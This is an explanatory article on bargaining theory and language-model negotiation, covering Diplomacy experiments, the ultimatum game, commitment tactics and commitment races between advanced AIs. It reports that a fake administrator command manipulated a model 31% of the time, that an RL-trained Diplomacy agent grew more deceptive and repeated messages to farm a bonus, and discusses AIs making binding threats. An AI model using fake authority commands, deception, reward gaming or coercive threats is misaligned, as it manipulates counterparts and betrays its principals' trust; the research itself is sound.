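In another experiment, the researchers set up a game in which all six other powers, played by Mistral Small, considered Turkey an enemy. Models playing Turkey had one round of talks to improve these relationships and were told which method to use. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey, succeeded 31% of the time. The researchers measured what Mistral Small recorded about its relationships, not whether it stopped attacking. Other models may also be harder to fool.

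### Human tactics and trained agents

People who do well at Diplomacy tend to discuss concrete moves. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages in a large set of online games between people. All eight tactics it labelled correlated with gaining more supply centres in the same game year. The correlation was strongest for proposing or discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest, and players who wrote more also used more of every tactic, so the results may partly show that active players do better.

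In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared these human messages with replies that three small models wrote in 1,000 situations from the same games. The largest, Magistral 24B, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama 8B trained for step-by-step reasoning differed most, especially in how often it discussed moves and shared information about other players. All three had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal opinions. Further training on messages from successful human players narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped the models win. The models wrote only single replies, so the study can't show whether they would have kept their promises.

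In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on games of Diplomacy. The model gained a point for each centre it won and lost a point for each centre it lost, with small bonuses for holding extra centres and sending messages. The score did not reward honesty or keeping promises. The researchers then used software to search the transcripts for patterns that changed during training.

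One of the clearest changes was a kind of compromise. As training went on, the agent more often proposed dividing the map into "your area" and "my area", so that the two sides could expand without fighting. The researchers showed volunteers pairs of excerpts and asked which came from later in training. They were right about half the time without a hint, but every time when they knew about this pattern. Knowing that the agent made more ultimatums as training went on also helped.

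The software also linked training to explicit exchanges, in which the agent offered one favour for another. The evidence for this is weaker, because the hint didn't help the volunteers, who were right 46% of the time with it. Telling them that the agent had become more deceptive didn't help either. All these results come from only 277 answers about 18 patterns, some of which were hard to spot in short excerpts. The bonus for messages also distorted the agent's behaviour, since it learned to send the same message repeatedly.

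Yan and colleagues then gave an untrained copy of the model a list of ten behaviours from their analysis, including building coalitions and exchanging favours. The copy averaged 43.7 over ten games with the list and 38.2 over ten games without it. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the copy was given all ten behaviours at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much exchanging favours contributed.

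## Refusing unfair offers in the ultimatum game

Bin Tareaf tested models with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10. If the responder refuses, both get nothing and the game ends. Unlike a Diplomacy player who dislikes an offer, the responder can't bargain, stall or take revenge later.

Game theorists solve the game by starting from the last move, a method called backward induction. A responder choosing between $1 and nothing should take the $1. The proposer can predict this, so it offers $1 and keeps $9. By this argument, a strong optimizer in the responder's position would accept the $1.

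In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the game to selling a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so the surplus is $3,000. If the buyer convincingly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller can take 10% of the surplus or keep the car, which is the same choice as being offered $1 out of $10 in the ultimatum game.

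### What people offer and refuse

People rarely play the way backward induction predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites a review of 37 studies in which proposers offered 40% on average. Responders often refuse smaller offers. Yudkowsky lists the acceptance rates from one experiment, and approximate rates for people who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The proposer's average gain is the amount they keep multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts.

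| Offer | Average responders accept | Proposer's average gain | High scorers accept | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Against average responders, a proposer who cares only about money earns the most by offering $5 and almost as much by offering $4, so high offers don't prove that proposers are generous. Some proposers probably are generous, because people typically give away 20% to 30% in the dictator game, where the other person can't refuse. High scorers still refuse $1 about three times out of four, so carelessness doesn't explain the refusals.

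One explanation is that people dislike getting less than others. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a formula for this from Fehr and Schmidt. A responder who accepts an offer of *q* out of 10 gets *q* but suffers from the gap between the two shares, which is 10 − 2*q*. With α as the strength of the dislike, accepting is worth

*q* − α(10 − 2*q*)

and refusing is worth nothing. The responder therefore accepts when *q* is above 10α/(1 + 2α). With α = 0 any positive offer will do, and with α = 0.75 the offer has to be above $3. A responder like this can be a strong optimizer, since the definition allows any goals, and refusing $2 is then the best available action.

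The formula can't be the whole explanation. Yudkowsky cites a 2003 experiment by Falk and colleagues in which responders accepted $2 far more often when they knew the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. The split was the same in both cases, so a dislike of inequality should have led to just as many refusals. People seem to care about what the proposer could have done instead.

Norms can explain this better. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models people who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In the model, people who give this question enough weight never propose an offer they would refuse. This fits earlier findings that responders are more likely to refuse an offer below what they would have proposed.

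Another possible explanation is that people refuse low offers to protect their reputation. Refusing can bring better offers if later proposers hear about it, and people may carry the habit into laboratory games where later proposers won't find out.

### How a policy of refusal can pay

Suppose a responder meets ten proposers in turn, and each proposer knows how the earlier games went. A responder who accepts everything is offered $1 each time and ends with $10. A second responder refuses anything below $5. The first two proposers offer $1 and get nothing, so the other eight offer $5. The second responder gives up $2 by refusing and ends with $40.

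A responder who plays a single game with a stranger can't build a reputation for refusing unfair offers. Yudkowsky argues that refusal can still be rational if the proposer can predict what the responder will do, for example because both are computer programs that can read each other's code. Causal decision theory, the standard view, judges an action only by its effects, so it tells a responder who has been offered $1 to accept, since refusing would only lose the dollar. Yudkowsky prefers a group of theories called logical decision theory, in which an agent also counts the effects of others predicting its choice. If the proposer works out the responder's answer before making the offer, it has no reason to offer $1 to a responder that would refuse it.

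The two views therefore disagree about whether a strong optimizer should choose the best response to each offer or the best policy for all offers. The best response to the $1 offer is to take it. But if the proposer can see the optimizer's policy, the best policy is to refuse low offers, and the optimizer will seldom receive one.

But the same argument implies that refusing everything below $9 is better than refusing everything below $5, because a proposer who can't change the responder's policy will offer $9 to keep $1. A proposer could likewise adopt a policy of never offering more than $1. When both sides reason this way, neither has an obvious advantage, and they may end up with nothing. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution to this problem from first principles.

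### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's informal solution starts from a division that the responder considers fair, here $5 each. The responder accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer with a probability just small enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

A proposer who suggests 6:4 would keep $6. If the responder accepts with probability 5/6, the proposer expects 6 × 5/6 = $5, the same as from an even split. The responder therefore accepts slightly less often than that, which makes 6:4 slightly worse for the proposer than 5:5. For 8:2 the probability is slightly under 5/8. Yudkowsky suggests this formula for an offer of *q*:

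probability of accepting = (5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

The exponent of 1.01 provides the "slightly less". It gives the following results:

| Offer | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

A simpler policy is to refuse every offer below $5. That also removes the incentive to make low offers, but it does badly when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks 6:4 is fair because they did more of the work, both sides get nothing under this policy. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they still reach a deal 83% of the time.

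The rule wastes some money whenever the two sides disagree. With an 8:2 split, the players' combined expected payoff is $6.22 of the $10. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. He accepted some waste in order to remove the reason to lie, and tried to keep that waste small.

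The policy only works if the proposer knows about it and believes it. In the usual experiment the players can't communicate, so a proposer would have to guess the policy. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an online post about the rule, adds that random acceptance may encourage optimistic proposers to take their chances with a low offer rather than give in. With a fixed cutoff, an offer below it has no chance of being accepted.

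The post's author tried something similar at work, in the risk analytics team of a financial technology company. Before a performance review, the author told the boss that the chance of staying would be 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning plan. The rating was average, so the author rolled a ten-sided die, got a six and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered a cryptographic way to verify it, but the boss didn't think that was necessary. Another commenter warned that in most workplaces, tying a resignation to a die roll would permanently damage trust.

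A proposer who believes that most responders follow the rule may still have reason to make low offers if some responders accept them more often. In Yudkowsky's example, responders accept $3 with a 70% probability, so the proposer expects $7 × 0.7 = $4.90. Suppose some softer responders accept it 90% of the time, which raises the expected amount to $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft and the proposer can't tell which, offering $3 earns more on average than offering $5. Responders would then have to refuse more often to protect themselves, which could be why people refuse low offers more often than the rule requires.

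The responder also has to know how much the proposer would keep. In the bicycle sale, a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit can't tell whether a price of 90 gives the seller most of the surplus or very little, and so can't calculate the right probability.

The hardest question is where the idea of fairness comes from. Yudkowsky mentions the Shapley value, a formula that divides a joint gain according to what each party contributes, but doesn't derive it from the decision theory. The refusal rule does make exaggerating unprofitable. If a responder insists that $9 is fair, a proposer who thinks $5 is fair can offer $9 with at most 55% probability, and otherwise make an offer that the responder will refuse. The responder then expects at most $4.95, less than the $5 from an even split.

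A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asked why a responder shouldn't announce a greedier schedule, such as accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best reply is to offer two-thirds, which the responder accepts 44% of the time. The responder then expects only $2.96, so this schedule backfires. But a better-designed greedy schedule would still succeed against a proposer who simply makes the most profitable offer under whatever policy the responder announces. The rule therefore protects against exaggeration only if both sides refuse to reward it and have reasonably similar ideas of fairness.

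### What models offer and demand

In April 2026, Affonso published results for 25 models playing 38 classic games. The newest included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which later models have overtaken. Each prompt explained the rules in words and listed the results of earlier rounds.

Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total as proposers in the ultimatum game, close to what people offer. OpenAI's newest models offered less. Most of the games, apparently including this one, lasted ten rounds. Repeated rounds give a proposer an extra reason to offer more, so these offers are not strictly comparable with those people make in a single round.

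Affonso also used the Nash demand game, in which two players each ask for a share of 100 points at the same time. If the demands total 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 points, while OpenAI's newest models asked for more. Two players who each ask for 41 leave 18 points unclaimed. A strong optimizer that expected the other player to ask for 41 would ask for 59.

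The models were cautious in chicken too. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if neither swerves they crash. Affonso's risk index measures how often a model takes the risky option, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09. It is sensible to swerve almost every time against a reckless driver, but doing so gives up an easy win if the other driver nearly always swerves too. Affonso thinks this caution comes from training that penalises extreme outputs, but didn't test that.

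Affonso reports that models that cooperated more in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma did not ask for less when they bargained. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but their average demands when playing each other stayed between 32% and 51%.

This finding is tentative. It covers only the 16 mostly smaller models that played each other, and leaves out the four most cooperative ones, all made by Anthropic. The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, once per game and program. The pattern also reverses between companies. Anthropic's models were generally more cooperative and asked for less, while OpenAI's newest small models rarely cooperated and asked for more. The data do support the conclusion that a model's cooperation rate is a poor substitute for measuring how it bargains.

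The models' behavior in the last round hints at why they cooperated. A player who cooperates only to protect a reputation has no reason to do so in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56% of the time in round nine and 57% in round ten. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it simply doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game. If these habits carry over to the ultimatum game, Gemini 3 Pro would refuse low offers only while there were rounds left to play.

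### Which offers models refuse

Affonso's paper reports what models offered but not how often they refused offers. The clearest figures on refusal come from an older paper, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (July 2025), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues asked four models for the smallest share of $100 they would accept. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B also accepted less than people do, but DeepSeek-V3 did not.

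GPT-4o's answer is what backward induction recommends, but its other choices make it doubtful that the model was maximising its own payoff. In the dictator game, it consistently gave away $50 when it could have kept everything. Giving away half and accepting 1% from someone else looks more accommodating than selfish. The universal-rule reasoning that might explain people's refusals doesn't fit either, since GPT-4o accepted far less than it gave.

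Accepting $1 is also the easiest policy to exploit. Anyone can ask GPT-4o a hundred times to test whether it accepts $1, then offer that amount to an agent built on it. Human strangers can't test each other this way, so the argument for being known to refuse unfair offers may apply better to language models than to people.

Other studies found more refusals. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* summarises several in which models, like people, turned down low offers unless the prompt told them to act as purely rational maximisers. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how researchers pose the question. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice, the results changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons across models and roles.

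There is less evidence on reasoning models. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, R1-Distill refused low offers when refusing paid more, which shows that it could follow the payoffs but not that it would accept a lower payoff to refuse an unfair offer. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, together with four models without built-in reasoning. Each agent was told to be greedy, fair or selfless. The game allowed up to five rounds of offers, so a refusal forfeited the payoff only in the last round.

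Yadav and colleagues expected greedy proposers to claim at least 70% and greedy responders to hold out for at least 60%. Those demands can't both be met, yet greedy pairs reached a deal in 93.7% of games, and pairs of the distilled DeepSeek model did so in every game. Telling the responder to be greedy hardly reduced the number of deals, since greedy proposers reached a deal with selfless responders in 95% of games. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may soften the effect of extreme instructions, but they didn't vary the training in their experiment.

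Other personas have a stronger effect on what responders accept. Wang and colleagues gave their four models 14 personas based on traits such as age, gender or occupation. The persona significantly changed the responder's answer in 29 of 56 comparisons, more than for any other role they tested. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, it did so in only 7 of 56.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had Llama 3.3 70B respond to offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. In one condition they told it to be altruistic, and in others they amplified internal patterns that correspond to altruism. Across their four tasks, amplifying such patterns generally worked better than a simple persona prompt. Prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning narrowed the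 gap.

In experiments, sadness and disgust also make people refuse unfair offers more often. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model that they let reason before answering. They induced the emotions with a prompt or by altering the model's internal activity. The payoffs stayed the same, so a responder that cared only about money would not have changed its answers.

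The model may have learned this pattern from human writing about emotions. When a prompt assigned it an emotion, the model reasoned calmly from that emotion as a premise, roughly "because I feel X, I choose Y". Tak and colleagues suggest that such prompts lead a model to apply everyday ideas about how emotions should influence choices. The model could have learned those ideas from published experiments on emotion and refusal or from ordinary writing, but they didn't test which.

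Training on the literature can't by itself explain which offers a model accepts, because the literature contains both answers. In textbooks a rational responder takes $1, but in experiments people usually refuse it. Changing the payoffs helps to show whether a model is reciting one of these answers or calculating its own. When Bin Tareaf did this, Qwen3-32B seemed to be imitating people, but the result comes from one model in one experiment.

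Newer models seem able to predict how people usually play. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on predicting human behaviour in economic games and surveys. General-purpose models predicted the average response fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. A model with this weakness might correctly predict that people often refuse $2 but be wrong about the particular person it is dealing with. Predicting other people's refusals is also a different task from deciding when to refuse on a client's behalf.

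### What people expect of an AI responder

When an agent refuses a $2 offer, its client loses that money, so it matters whether people think the agent should be allowed to refuse. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey in which 1,505 Americans rated how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split of a sum of ten. Some participants read about a human responder and others about a language model acting for a person. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

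Participants rated refusals by a model about as appropriate as refusals by a person. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ratings for refusing offers of 0, 1 or 2 were about 0.1 lower for the model, but these differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the eleven splits tested. Participants seem willing to let a model enforce fairness. However, the study measured approval in the abstract, and people might feel differently about an agent that had just lost their own money.

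In a companion experiment with 1,153 people in Britain, participants rated most ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game as less appropriate when a model chose them than when a person did, including every split that favoured the model's client. They rated an even split as the most appropriate choice for both models and people.

Participants also objected to a model giving away too much of its client's money. They considered it more appropriate for the responder to refuse an offer of more than half when it came from a model than when it came from a person. Their judgments of low offers did not differ significantly between the two. People may be harsher on AI in practice, since Niszczota and Antoniou cite two 2025 studies in which people were more likely to reject unfair offers from an AI than from a person. An agent that makes low offers for its client may therefore get fewer deals than the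 client would by making the same offers.

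## Holding out through commitments and threats

A responder who refuses every offer below $5 gets better offers only if proposers believe the refusals will continue. Saying so isn't enough, because anyone can say it. A commitment is more convincing, because the negotiator takes a step that makes backing down later either impossible or worse for them than losing the deal.

### How giving up an option can pay

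Schelling illustrated commitment with a house sale in which the seller knows the buyer would pay up to $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet. Any price above $16,000 now leaves him worse off than no deal, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

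The buyer doesn't need to be cleverer or richer than the seller to win, but the bet has to be visible to the seller and hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. The third person has reason to accept, because the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the bet pays nothing.

Negotiators can also use other people to make it harder for themselves to concede. Union leaders can persuade their members that $2 is achievable, so that settling for $1.60 would cause the leaders to lose their positions. A board can authorise its buying agent to pay up to $16,000 and then not meet again for months, so the agent cannot offer more. An AI agent could be in the same position if its owner fixed its limit and let the other side inspect the instruction. A claim that nobody can check is less effective. In Pan and colleagues'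 experiment, agents often called a flexible target "non-negotiable", but this hardly affected what they earned.

The tactic becomes dangerous when both sides can use it. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. If the two sides are in the same room, whoever says the words first wins. If they bargain by letter, each is bound as soon as they sign an offer, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign at $16,000 while the seller signs at $19,000, and no sale is possible. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because the other side's commitment can't deter them from making their own.

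### Crawford's theory of disagreement

Vincent Crawford modeled this risk formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, each side makes a demand before it knows how hard it will be to back down. If the demands clash, each side privately learns how hard backing down would be for it and decides whether to give way.

A simplified example shows why both sides take the risk. Ada and Ben are dividing a pot of 100, and each can demand 60 or 40. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, each has a 30% chance of being unable to back down, and otherwise backs down. If both back down, they split the pot evenly. If neither can, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, they get nothing. Each therefore expects 45.5 when both demand 60.

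| | Ben demands 40 | Ben demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada gets by demanding 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Ada expects by demanding 60 | 60 | 45.5 |

Ada and Ben each do better by demanding 60, whatever the other does. So they both demand 60 and lose 9% of their deals, although each would have preferred that they both ask for less.

More reliable commitments could remove the problem. If each side had a 50% chance of being unable to back down, a clash would be worth only 37.5 to Ada, less than the 40 she gets by giving way. One side could then demand 60 and the other would accept 40 at once. According to *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011), Crawford showed the same surprising pattern more generally, with every equilibrium involving some risk of disagreement when backing down is unlikely to be very costly.

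### Imitating a stubborn negotiator

A negotiator that hasn't committed to a demand can also benefit if the other side thinks it might have. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) modelled two players who each have a small chance of being a stubborn type, which always demands the same share and accepts only offers at least that good. A rational player can make the same demand and hope that the other side mistakes it for a stubborn type.

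In this model, once the two players have made incompatible demands, each can only hold out or concede by accepting the other's demand in full. Abreu and Gul derived this restriction from a more ordinary game of offers and counteroffers. If the players can make offers frequently, a player who proposes anything milder than its original demand shows that it isn't stubborn, and it then gives in almost immediately.

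To find how quickly a rational player gives in, call the players' demands *a_i* and *a_j*, and their discount rates *r_i* and *r_j*. A discount rate of 0.1 per month means that a payoff loses about 10% of its value with each month of waiting. Player *j* can give in now and get 1 − *a_i*. Waiting a little longer has a cost and a possible benefit:

- The cost is the delay to what *j* would get by giving in, which is *r_j* × (1 − *a_i*) per month.
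- The benefit is the chance that *i* gives in first, in which case *j* gets *a_j* instead of 1 − *a_i*. The gain is *a_i* + *a_j* − 1.

In equilibrium, *j* must be indifferent between waiting and giving in. If waiting were clearly better, *j* would never give in, and if it were clearly worse, *j* would give in at once. So the rate at which *i* concedes, multiplied by the gain, has to equal the cost:

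concession rate of *i* = *r_j* × (1 − *a_i*) / (*a_i* + *a_j* − 1)

If Ada and Ben each demand 0.6 of the pie and have discount rates of 0.1 per month, each gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per month. A player who has held out so far has about an 18% chance of giving in during the next month.

Only rational players give in, so each month of holding out makes a player look more likely to be stubborn. If Ada starts with a 1% chance of being stubborn, it takes ln(100)/0.2 = 23 months for Ben to become certain that she is. With a 5% chance, it takes only ln(20)/0.2 = 15 months. Abreu and Gul proved that both players must reach certainty at the same moment. If Ben became certain first, he would give in at that moment, and a rational Ada, expecting this, would refuse to give in just before it. She would then no longer be giving in at the steady rate that keeps Ben indifferent between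 holding out and giving in.

Suppose Ada has a 5% chance of being stubborn and Ben has a 1% chance. Ben's chance has to rise to match Ada's, so he gives in immediately 80% of the time. If he is still holding out after that, the chance that he is stubborn has risen from 1% to 5%. A difference of four percentage points therefore settles most of their negotiations in Ada's favor before any waiting begins.

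The table shows this case and three others. The last two columns give what each player expects to get if it is rational. Unless the first column gives a different value, both players demand 0.6, have discount rates of 0.1 and have a 1% chance of being stubborn.

| Situation | Who gives in at once | Ada expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical positions | Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ada has a 5% chance of being stubborn | Ben, 80% of the time | 0.56 | 0.40 |
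| Ada's discount rate is 0.05 | Ben, 90% of the time | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Ada demands 0.8 | Ada, 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.56 |

When two players are in identical positions, each expects to get no more than it would by giving in immediately. Delay wastes a fifth of the total they are dividing, even though both calculate perfectly.

Ada also does badly if she demands 0.8, because Ben would get only 0.2 by giving in and so loses little by waiting. Under Zeuthen's rule, too, a larger demand weakened Ada by leaving Ben with less to lose. A strong optimizer that imitates a stubborn type therefore has reason to imitate one whose demand is moderate.

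If stubborn types are extremely rare but come with many different demands, the delay disappears. The players then split the pie in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so a player with a rate of 0.05 gets two-thirds against one with a rate of 0.1. Rubinstein's formula gives the same split when offers follow each other quickly.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave this way. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced obstinate types into a bargaining experiment in *Bargaining and reputation*, the other participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

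### The commitment race

In the Abreu–Gul model, the stubborn types are simply there from the start. An AI that can rewrite its own code might turn itself into one. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could lead advanced AIs into disastrous conflicts. The argument has five steps:

1. Some agents choose actions only by their expected consequences. They don't care whether another agent's bad behaviour created the options they face. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a deliberately narrow sense.
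2. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment if refusing would be worse for it, unless giving in would invite too many further demands.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control what the other does. In chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car makes the other driver swerve.
4. An agent that learns about another's commitment will adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns more about the others, or even thinks more about what they might do.
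5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can make commitments that clash, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

A strong optimizer that picks the best response to each new situation fits the description in the first two steps. It would concede to anyone who had already made a binding commitment, so it would be wrong to claim that such an agent never concedes. But it would also have an incentive to commit first.

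An agent can commit first even if it acts later, because the order depends on which agent takes the other's commitment into account when it decides. An AI that predicts a commitment another AI will make next year may already be adapting to it.

Commitments can clash even when both sides only want to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than Nash's solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. The two solutions often give different splits. When Ada's utility was the square root of her amount, Nash's solution gave her about 33 of the 100 and Ben 67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 38. If Ada insists on 38 and Ben on 67, they fight because their demands add up to 105.

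Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may commit while they still understand little, even if they foresee this problem. Each agent has a reason to think longer, but has to weigh it against the advantage of moving early. They would all gain if everyone waited, but each gains by committing sooner.

Another objection to the worry about commitment races is that people seldom make brutal threats or fight destructive battles. Kokotajlo expects AIs to have fewer restraints. People can't bind themselves for life just by deciding to, while an AI might only have to edit its code to do so. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputations. These reasons suggest that commitment races are possible but don't show how likely they are, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

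The argument also assumes that agents find out about each other's commitments. A blindfolded driver can't see that the other has thrown out the steering wheel, so it gives them no reason to swerve. If drivers expect each other to wear blindfolds, they gain nothing by throwing out the wheel. Schelling makes the same point about a bargainer who can't receive letters. Blindfolds don't remove the danger, though, because two blindfolded drivers can still crash.

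### Whether capable reasoners would race

In a reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet an apparently committed opponent. If someone had committed to demanding $6 of $10, Yudkowsky would apply his rule for the ultimatum game and refuse just often enough that the demand earns less on average than an even split, however early the other side made it. An agent that foresees this response has no reason to commit to $6.

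Kokotajlo largely agrees that truly rational agents would handle such cases well. But an agent that refuses money so that others have no incentive to make greedy demands isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, and the AIs that people build might be consequentialists. Most experts, if asked to explain rationality, would offer a standard theory in which agents respond to the situation in front of them. An AI could also pick up such habits early in its development and make commitments before it had learned to reason better.

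An opponent can also use the strategy behind Yudkowsky's rule to target his idea of fairness. Suppose the opponent sincerely thinks that $6 is its fair share, and punishes anyone whose idea of fairness gives it less. Each side is trying to change the other's incentives, and each can describe the other as the bully. Yudkowsky would still refuse to reward the demand, so the opponent would gain nothing by it. But Yudkowsky would lose money too, and the argument doesn't show that most advanced AIs would settle on the same idea of fairness.

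Some researchers have hoped that updateless reasoning would help. An updateless agent chooses a policy based on its initial beliefs, before it observes anything, and then sticks to it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $100. If it lands tails, they pay the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ($1,000 − $100)/2 = $450, so the updateless agent pays.

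An agent that chooses its policy before negotiating can resist threats, because it can decide in advance that giving in is a bad policy. But how well its policy works depends on its initial beliefs. Suppose it is dividing 100 units with a counterpart and gets nothing if they don't agree. If it believes that 90% of counterparts would accept a demand for 80, it expects to average 72 by always demanding 80, more than the 50 from an even split. If two agents with these beliefs meet, both demand 80 and get nothing, even though each chose the best policy given its beliefs.

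In comments on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that the agent still has to decide in advance how much its actions should depend on what it learns. An agent that adjusts to its counterpart avoids some fights, but a counterpart that foresees the adjustment can exploit it. How much to adjust depends on the agent's initial beliefs, so two agents with different beliefs can choose policies that clash.

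Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem by itself. A superintelligence could easily beat a human at Go, because the human doesn't improve as the machine does, but beating a copy of itself would stay hard however intelligent it became. Bargaining between equals may be more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents find better ways to coordinate and also better ways to get a little more for themselves.

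Others are more optimistic. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that real bargainers are better off than the drivers in a game of chicken because they aren't limited to driving straight or swerving. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a proposal from 2023, would let an agent revisit a commitment when it learns of a possibility it had never considered. That would correct some hasty commitments, but a counterpart could still be unsure which commitments the agent would keep.

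Commitments can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other has bound itself in the same way. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this works because both players want the same outcome. Bargainers, in contrast, may agree that a deal is better than a fight but disagree about which deal to make.

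### Making a failed threat less harmful

If nobody can guarantee that commitments won't clash, another option is to make the clashes less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda in April 2026 on one way to do this, called safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents negotiate that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair.

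The agenda gives an example in which two AIs can each create a successor that will demand 60% of some resource no matter what. Because each needs time to check what the other has done, both may commit to the demand before they see that they have clashed. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if it finds an incompatible one. But an agent that makes this promise invites others to demand more, so it may prefer to keep its demand fixed.

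The best-known safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent's owner adds to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose Bob has an AI agent to run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead.

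To see who gains, suppose the adverts would cost Bob $1,000 in lost sales, his agent refuses 30% of such threats, and Alice always follows through when it refuses.

| | Threat to run adverts | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bob's agent gives in | 70% | 70% |
| Alice's loss when it refuses | $100 | $100 |
| Bob's loss when it refuses | $1,000 | $0 |
| Bob's average loss from threats that Alice carries out | $300 | $0 |

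Bob saves $300 on average and Alice is no worse off. He could try to do better by committing his agent never to give in, but this would harm Alice, and she might have committed herself first. A surrogate goal does not change her bargaining position.

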